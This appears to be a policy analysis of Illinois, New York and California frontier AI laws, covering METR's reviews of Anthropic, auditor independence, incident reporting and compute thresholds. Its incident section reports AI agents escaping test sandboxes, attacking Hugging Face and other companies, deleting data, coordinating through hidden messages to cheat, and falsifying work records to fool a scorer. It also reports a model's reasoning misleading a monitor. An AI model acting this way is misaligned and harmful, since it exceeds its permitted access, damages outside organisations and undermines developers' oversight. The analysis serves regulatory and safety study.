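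METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything". In its reviews, METR assesses whether a company's evidence supports its claims about risk, while an Illinois auditor will check whether the company followed the law and its own framework. The two tasks overlap when a company has promised to act once its models cross some threshold, because someone then has to determine whether they have crossed it.

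### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its models might pose, and METR has reviewed several of them. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the February report's claim that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had based this claim partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

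METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An auditor could likewise find that a company's conclusion is right but its document does not establish it.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a later and much less extensive review, based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

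The acceleration study was much more extensive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

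While this work was under way, Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), promising a METR team "employee-like access" and naming SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto but could still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR could say publicly whether it thought the redactions were justified.

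In reports published three weeks later, METR described a broader right for Anthropic to redact "any non-public information". METR had started the work two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference.

### What the August report understated

The study examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models do much of the work of building their successors, new capabilities could arrive faster than the company can test them or prepare safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for such acceleration. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that the company has updated this threshold since its previous report.

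In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

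METR's practical disagreement with Anthropic was fairly narrow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes her view that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed".

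The sentence about a factor of two is an example of what an Illinois auditor may have to judge, since the state laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was probably not false. It could still mislead readers who took it to mean a factor of, say, 1.4 and couldn't know that the company thought two was plausible. Anthropic could answer that it privately considered even its central estimate too high, which would support a defense of good faith. Only someone who had read both versions could have raised the issue.

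METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that the index score had been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa notes that METR's team was not unanimous.

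That range matters for audits, because a commitment is only easy to audit if somebody can measure what triggers it. If a company promised to add safeguards once AI had doubled its pace of research, an auditor with all of METR's evidence could not say with confidence whether the company had reached that point.

### The redacted evidence

METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster, but METR did not endorse this reasoning. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR's comment that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

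Anthropic largely accepted the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons then tried to get the missing material. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR but could not provide the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He recognized the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but argued that Anthropic could still show the report to his committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11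 December.

Byrne's argument is good, and it applies to Illinois too. Anthropic has a serious reason not to publish a description of how to do AI research faster, because it could speed up the race that worries the company. But a confidential copy held by the government would not help a competitor unless it leaked. Illinois officials have no routine right to an unredacted audit report, so an official who wanted to see the redacted material might start by writing a letter, as Byrne did.

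METR had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Readers of an Illinois audit may not learn this, because the Illinois act does not guarantee the auditor a say in how the developer explains its redactions. An auditor could ask for the same right in its contract.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

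In the central calculation, the auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.6. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 does not prohibit employers from using a tool with a low ratio, so it relies mostly on disclosure, as the frontier laws do.

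For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18, about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor in the decision. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and one that decides it is not publishes no audit. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They also found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not apply to them.

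A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had received only two. Complaints are a poor measure of compliance because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

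The gap between one and 17 is probably the most useful result for Illinois, because both sets of officials examined the same companies. The department lacked either the expertise or the persistence to find what the state's auditors found. Illinois's emergency management agency could have the same difficulty with a frontier audit report, particularly a heavily redacted one.

The low rate of publication under New York City's Local Law 144 is less likely to recur in Illinois. Perhaps half a dozen companies will owe an Illinois audit, far fewer than the number of employers in New York City, and journalists and watchdog groups follow all of them. If a company on Illinois's public list of large frontier developers published no audit summary, people would notice within weeks. Illinois's maximum penalty is also higher, at $1 million for a first violation, compared with $500 to $1,500 per violation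 under Local Law 144.

However, the problem of employers deciding for themselves whether the law covered them could recur with AI developers. A developer knows how much computing power it used in training and outsiders mostly do not, so a company that never registered would resemble the 373 employers without a posted audit.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how confident they can be in an auditor's conclusions. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that would still work if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. If two auditors both report that a company kept its promises, readers can be more confident in the report from the auditor who accepted fewer claims without checking them.

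The difference is easiest to see with Alder, the hypothetical developer that promised a biological-weapons test before every release and skipped one. How someone could detect the skipped test depends on what Alder does next.

- **Level 1:** The auditor spends a few weeks on one system, with some non-public information but mostly what the company chooses to supply. If Alder hands over its test records honestly, the auditor sees that one is missing.
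- **Level 2:** The auditor looks at the whole organization, with wider access to internal records and staff. If a manager says that the team ran the test but lost the file, the auditor can ask the engineers who would have run it.
- **Level 3:** The auditor has deep and continuing access and does not depend on the company's account. If somebody writes a false test record afterwards, the auditor can compare it with computer logs that would show whether the test used any processing time.
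- **Level 4:** The auditor assumes that the company may falsify the logs too. Catching this would take records that Alder could not alter, such as measurements from tamper-resistant hardware.

Brundage and colleagues treat the first level as roughly the best current practice and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The highest level, which they intend for uses such as checking compliance with an international treaty, needs technology that nobody has yet built for this purpose.

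METR's acceleration study probably belongs around the second level. METR saw internal data from across the company and interviewed staff, but it relied on Anthropic for accurate records and could not demand anything the company declined to share.

### The level that Illinois requires

The Illinois act does not mention assurance levels, and different parts of it correspond to different levels. It resembles level 2 in that assessing internal controls requires a view of the whole organization and the auditor has fairly wide access to unredacted documents.

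But the act does not guarantee interviews, so an auditor could perhaps comply by reading the files the company provided, finding them consistent and signing the report, which is closer to level 1. The act does not require the continuous access of level 3, since companies must only retain an auditor each year. The best reading is that Illinois requires an audit with the scope of level 2 but allows the depth of level 1.

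The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" may raise that minimum. Accountants who check compliance with a law distinguish an "examination" from a "review". In an examination, the accountant gathers enough evidence to state an opinion with reasonable confidence, usually by inspecting original records and testing whether controls work. In a review, the accountant mostly asks questions and looks for anything that seems odd. The Illinois auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied". An examination produces that kind of positive statement, and an auditor who only asked questions would have trouble defending one.

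Frontier audits are easier than financial audits in one way, because an auditor can check every model release. A developer might release five models in a year, while a large company has so many transactions that a financial auditor can test only a sample. Checking commitments about daily internal use, such as a promise to monitor AI agents for attempts to evade controls, would still require sampling.

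### Whether there are enough auditors

METR's study gives a rough idea of the work involved. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 weeks of one person's time, to study a single question at a single company. If six developers each needed that much work on each of the ten subjects of a safety framework, the total would be around 1,650 weeks, or about 36 people working for a year. This is probably an overestimate, because many of the subjects should take far less effort than measuring research acceleration.

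Thirty-six people is a large number for this field, though it would be small for an accounting firm. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, puts METR's entire staff at about 35 and argues that this is far too few to check a company with thousands of employees. Finding staff may be harder than raising money, since METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Accenture's involvement also suggests that large professional firms will enter the market if there is paid work.

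Auditors who understand frontier training and have no ties to the companies are hard to find, since most people learn the subject by working at those companies or alongside their staff. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with similarly close ties to a client might have to step aside. Illinois's ban on financial interests does not address friendships, and a strict rule against such friendships might leave nobody competent to do the work.

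METR's record is some evidence that such ties don't necessarily stop a reviewer from criticizing a company. METR found the February report's evidence inadequate and said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold. SE Gyges wrote before the second finding. But outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer with no connection to Anthropic would have been harsher.

### Whether the audited company should pay

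METR accepts no payment from Anthropic, but it does accept free tokens for using the company's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. SE Gyges objects that tokens are Anthropic's main product and are worth a great deal of money. He also traces some of METR's funding, through an intermediary, to donors who have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

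Illinois's arrangement is more direct, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Public companies have paid their own financial auditors for generations, and investors still rely on the results, but the arrangement has failed badly at times. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts.

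Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which still let companies pay their auditors but added safeguards. It created a public board to inspect audit firms and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also required the lead partner on an audit to rotate after five years, and independent directors, rather than managers, to hire the auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result but has none of these safeguards, so the comparison with financial auditing supports the Illinois system less than it first appears to.

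Some of the best evidence on auditor payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment in which they changed this system for a randomly chosen group of plants. A central fund paid these plants' auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

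Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of having companies pay their own auditors, and the alternatives, in an appendix. A pooled fund would be fairly easy to design for frontier AI, because New York already plans to divide the cost of its AI office among large developers. Illinois could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself. Random assignment might not be practical with so few qualified firms, but even a rule that only the state could dismiss an auditor would reduce the pressure to please the client.

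### Whether the audit would only check paperwork

METR found the miscounted survey answer and the difference between the public and private estimates by comparing the company's claims with the evidence behind them, without testing an unreleased model. Critics of compliance audits worry that auditors will confirm that documents exist without learning whether anything is safe, but METR's reviews show that reading documents can achieve more than that.

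The objection is harder to answer when the documents are accurate but the promises are weak. A financial auditor also does not judge whether a business is sound, and a company can receive a clean opinion shortly before it goes bankrupt. But a financial auditor checks the accounts against rules that an outside body wrote for every company, while an Illinois auditor will check a developer mostly against the developer's own framework.

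Frontier auditors also have fewer outside sources to check against than financial auditors, who can ask a client's bank to confirm its balance. Nearly all the evidence about whether a developer ran a safety test is on the developer's own systems. Cloud providers and outside testing firms may have some useful records, but the Illinois act gives the auditor no right to demand anything from them.

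## The 2026 test escapes: one incident under three reporting rules

An annual audit may reveal a failure many months after it happened. The state laws rely on incident reports for faster notice, but a series of events in 2026 showed how little the reporting requirements cover. AI models undergoing hacking tests at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organizations. California's law was the only one of the three in force, and a state official said the most serious case fell below its reporting threshold.

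### OpenAI and Hugging Face

A company tests how well a model can hack by giving it a practice target inside a closed environment, called a sandbox, and asking it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The company usually switches off the safeguards that stop customers from using the model for cyberattacks, to see the model's full ability.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model had escaped during such a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI never planned to release the research model. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) later gave a fuller account. The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to reach the internet and to leave each other messages. They then looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems.

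The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behavior with OpenAI's permission. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, each working on its own task, used the shared messages to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

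The attack did not help the agents cheat. OpenAI found that most of them already had the right answers but wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found those answers.

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those findings were. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the attack the next day.

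### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported three break-ins on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth on 9 September. In each case, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

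- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data, and also deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
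- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it realized that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. By September, it had run further experiments and judged the behavior misaligned. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems they attacked were real. It found no attempt to conceal anything, evade oversight or coordinate with other agents. It has arranged for METR to investigate independently.

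Other cases came to light that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its testing of Mythos 5. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta also disclosed a break-in during testing, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May.

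### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A developer must report an event only if it is a "critical safety incident". The three laws define this term identically, as any of the following:

1. someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
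4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior.

Neither company reported any physical injury, which rules out the categories for model weights and loss of control. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the law counts a loss of control only if it injures someone. A loss of control that destroyed $900 million worth of data would not count, and the damage would also fall below the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk.

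The Hugging Face attack resembled a catastrophic risk in kind, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the definition lists. But the definition also includes the scale of the damage, so it is hard to see how such a risk has materialized when the damage is thousands of times smaller than the definition requires. Someone could still argue that the attack was a small-scale version of the risk, since the second category refers to "harm" without giving a minimum.

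The remaining category, deception, is harder to decide. Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, and found uncertainty at every step. One uncertainty was factual, because as of July nobody had published whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Greenblatt's August findings partly answer this. Agents tried to falsify records of their work, mainly to mislead the automated scorer, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

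The state could argue that the scorer works on OpenAI's behalf, so fooling it deceives OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that software for grading answers is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. The state would have a stronger argument about the falsified records, since a company also relies on those to see what its agents have done.

The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena also think the incident arguably falls outside the exception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception when it describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

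They consider the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest to satisfy, because an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass harm. OpenAI weakened that argument somewhat by calling the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. Still, under the statutes, the deception must demonstrate the added risk, and most of what the incident revealed about catastrophic risk came from the hacking. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable, though not certain, case for not reporting.

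Anthropic's case is stronger. Its models went through an open connection, so they had no barrier to subvert, and Anthropic found no concealment. The case is weaker in one respect, because when Anthropic later ran a new monitoring system on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. But the monitor was not in use during the incident, and the model may have been rationalizing its actions rather than trying to fool anyone.

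It is also unclear whether the duty applied to Anthropic, because it covers only frontier models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026.

### What California heard

Outsiders can't tell whether any of the companies filed a report, because California keeps these reports confidential. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Those authorities may or may not include the Office of Emergency Services.

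At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office said he thought the attack was not reportable. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings on the agents' behavior more than two weeks later, so his statement doesn't settle whether the falsified records counted as deception, unless the Office had already seen that evidence privately.

Legislators were also working from an incomplete summary of reportable incidents. The background paper for that hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), lists incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but omits deception, the only category that might have applied.

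### A reportable incident at noon on a Monday

Suppose that at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer recognizes that one of its frontier models has been secretly disabling the company's monitoring, in a way that clearly meets the definition. All three reporting duties will be in force by then.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one did | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
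| Report due | Tuesday 16 March (15 days) | Noon on Thursday 4 March (72 hours) | Noon on Thursday 4 March (72 hours) |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| If death or serious physical injury is imminent | Noon on Tuesday 2 March, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Available through public-records requests | No | No | No |
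| First annual summary due | 1 January 2027 | 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly sets the state's deadline at 72 hours. Each state can also accept a federal report instead of a state report if it has designated an equivalent federal rule.

The deadlines in the table assume that the developer learned everything at noon on Monday. If its engineers already had logs showing the problem at noon on the previous Friday, Illinois's 72-hour deadline would arguably have passed by the time managers recognized the problem on Monday. A company therefore can't safely wait for its lawyers to agree on how to classify an incident before it starts counting the hours.

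New York's wording is less clear because the New York State Senate's text joins two starting points for the deadline with "or". A developer might argue that it can wait for the later one, a formal determination. DIGIT would probably answer that the earlier one counts, since otherwise a developer could delay the deadline by putting off its decision. California's word "discovering" is similarly unclear about whether a developer must know only what happened or also that it legally qualifies.

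None of the definitions settles whose knowledge counts as the company's. At OpenAI, one team saw forbidden activity in May that the leaders responding in July did not understand. If that activity had been reportable, the state could have argued that the company learned of it in May, while the company could have argued that it learned of it in July. Large developers risk a civil penalty for reporting late, so they have good reason to make sure such observations reach the people who file reports.

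A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its January incident only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and two of the three organizations affected by the earlier incidents had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. A company that never searched its records would have had nothing to report. The safety framework partly addresses this, because large developers must use it to describe how they identify critical safety incidents.

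### The 24-hour rule

The emergency deadline applies when a developer finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. This authority may be different from the office that receives ordinary reports, so the safest course is to contact it within a day and still file the usual report on time.

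The rule has a serious gap because it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. Suppose an escaped model is interfering with a hospital's computers and endangering patients, but has not yet caused an injury or a catastrophe. Unless the model also deceived its developer in the required way, the 24-hour duty would not seem to apply until a patient was harmed. This defeats much of the purpose of an emergency rule, although any sensible company would call the authorities anyway, and other laws might require it to.

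### What stays confidential

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, but officials can share the reports within government. California officials may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, according to the statute text reproduced by Counsel Stack. CalMatters (2025) notes that these recipients may also get versions with trade secrets removed. Illinois has a similar list of permitted recipients. In New York, the exemption still applies after DIGIT passes a report to another government body.

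New York also lets DIGIT share summaries of the risk from a company's internal use of its models, while Illinois's sharing clause mentions only incident reports and its law restricts the summaries to staff who need to know. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because these summaries may contain the information that matters most to national security.

The public will see only anonymized, combined information in each state's annual summary. With so few developers, officials may struggle to describe an incident usefully without identifying the company. There may also be no incidents that meet the current definition.

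The laws also do not require a developer to tell the victim, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, might require notice in some cases. Hugging Face discovered its own breach, but the organizations that Anthropic's models entered learned of theirs because Anthropic chose to notify them. A report to an emergency agency might not have reached those organizations.

### Proposals to widen reporting

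On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, according to The Next Web, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and expose its confidential information.

The definition in that proposal matters more than the extension to unreleased models. SB 53 already covers incidents involving a frontier model that a company uses only internally, so the Hugging Face attack was excluded mainly because the law requires injury, catastrophe or deception. OpenAI's wording would plainly cover that attack and most of Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. The wording would not cover a break-in limited to the developer's own systems, even though it may be an earlier warning.

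Arnold and Llerena would go further and base reporting on what would most change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. Loss of control and model theft would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. They also want agencies to have the power to adjust the rules and investigate, because the present reports contain little more than a date and a short description. DIGIT could perhaps begin this in New York under section 1429, without a new law.

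Other proposals rely on the companies. METR wants them to log incidents systematically and submit the most serious to independent investigation, according to The Decoder. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Illinois representative Daniel Didech jointly asked the leading companies to agree on a safety pact. A pact could take effect sooner than amendments to the three statutes, but attorneys general could not enforce it as a reporting law.

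### The case against reporting too much

The Office of Emergency Services has defended the narrow definition by saying that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. In its search, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and marked 9.2 million for closer review, which found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. A law requiring reports of every suspicious sign would overwhelm a small state office, but one requiring reports of confirmed break-ins would have produced only four from Anthropic.

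Cost is another objection. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared makes systems for controlling AI, said OpenAI's proposal could create a "moat" by imposing expenses that smaller rivals cannot easily absorb, though he accepted that the protections may be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His objection applies much more to monitoring than to reporting. OpenAI says monitoring takes substantial engineering and computing power, while sending the state a few paragraphs about a confirmed break-in costs very little.

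On 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI warned against expanding the states' role. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) supported reporting of serious incidents but cautioned against "mission creep", arguing that states should not manage major national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. His argument is a good reason to send difficult cases to federal experts, but a state can forward a report without analyzing the model itself.

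To ease the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company dealing with an emergency could send a simple notice first and a full account after containing the problem, while less urgent events could go into periodic reports. They also warn that if a duty to share information begins only when a company assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the company has a reason to assess less. Wider reporting would therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor, which is the more expensive part of what OpenAI proposed.

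## Models trained below 10^26 operations: a gap in all three laws

The duty to report incidents, like most duties in the three laws, applies only to frontier models, which take more than 10^26 operations to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below that line, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credits better training methods with most of the recent growth in model capabilities and thinks public estimates of Claude's training computation have usually been too high.

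Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The state laws count that stage too, so the statement would matter less if the figure left it out.

Another commenter in the thread, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that Claude Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 exceeded 10^26 operations, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably did not. If he is right, Opus 4.7 and the early version of Opus 4.6 that broke into outside systems during Anthropic's tests were not frontier models under these laws, so Anthropic would have had no duty to report what they did, even if someone had died.

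Kaplan's use of "most" also suggests that at least one Claude model passed the threshold, which would make Anthropic a frontier developer. This had been unclear from outside lists.

### Why all three states have the same gap

CSIS traces the high computing thresholds in American bills to President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California had already used the threshold in SB 1047 and kept it in SB 53. New York and Illinois then copied SB 53.

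A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside all three laws. If the states had chosen different tests, one law might have covered a model that another missed. Closing the gap everywhere would require all three legislatures to amend their laws. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller models could also be dangerous, but a year later he signed a law with the same computing threshold.

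The laws also make the gap hard to see. Developers do not have to state in a transparency report how much computing went into a model. An outsider who finds no report for a new model usually can't tell whether the developer broke the law or used too little computing to need one.

### How the count works

Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations. No transparency report is due. The developer then spends another 4 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning to improve the model's programming. The definition in the New York State Senate's text, which matches California's, includes this later training. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the improved model is a frontier model and its release requires a report.

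The count applies to each model, not to everything a company trains. If the developer had instead made two versions of the original, one for programming and one for conversation, and spent 2 × 10^25 operations on each, it would have used the same amount of computing overall. But each version's total, including the original's training, would be only 9 × 10^25 operations, so probably neither would qualify as a frontier model.

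The definitions have another gap when two companies share the training. Suppose one company publishes the weights of the original model and a second company adds the 4 × 10^25 operations. The result seems to be a frontier model. Yet California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used more than 10^26 operations on the model. Read literally, the definitions would leave this frontier model without a frontier developer.

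Distillation is a harder case. A developer might train a large "teacher" model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then use its answers to train a separate "student" model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The student may learn much of what the teacher can do, though its own training used only a quarter as many operations. The text leaves unclear whether any of the teacher's computing counts toward the student's total.

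The state could argue that the definition only lists what the count "shall include", so other computing that contributed to the model can count too. The most natural addition would be the computing used to generate the teacher's answers, but that probably wouldn't bring the total to the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses about two operations per weight for each word or word fragment it writes. A teacher with a trillion weights that wrote five trillion fragments would use about 10^25 operations, which would bring the student's total to only 6 × 10^25. To reach the threshold, the state would have to count the teacher's own training as well.

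The developer has the better argument. The student is a new model with its own weights, so nobody modified "a preceding foundation model" to make it. New York's legislative history supports this reading, because the June 2025 bill expressly covered distilled models and the final law does not. That deletion is only moderate evidence, since legislators replaced the whole text with California's and may not have considered distillation separately. The answer would change if the developer made the student by removing parts of the teacher and retraining the rest. That looks much more like a modification, so all of the teacher's training operations would count toward the student's total.

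### Never crossing the line and crossing it once

Cedar, a hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue, has trained many models, none with more than 8 × 10^25 operations. However capable those models are, Cedar is not a frontier developer and has no obligations under the three laws. It doesn't need a safety framework or an audit. Even the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may not cover it, because that ban applies only to frontier developers. Other laws, such as those against consumer fraud, still apply.

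Elm is the same size and trained one model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 2025. Its models since then have been smaller and better. Elm remains a frontier developer because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit. But its framework only has to cover its "frontier models", which means the old one. Elm does not have to publish transparency reports for the newer models or report incidents involving them. Illinois would still require Elm to hire an auditor every year, who could spend most of the audit on Elm's least important model.

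Elm's employees are somewhat better protected than Cedar's, because California's whistleblower rules would cover an eligible Elm employee who reported a danger from one of the newer models.
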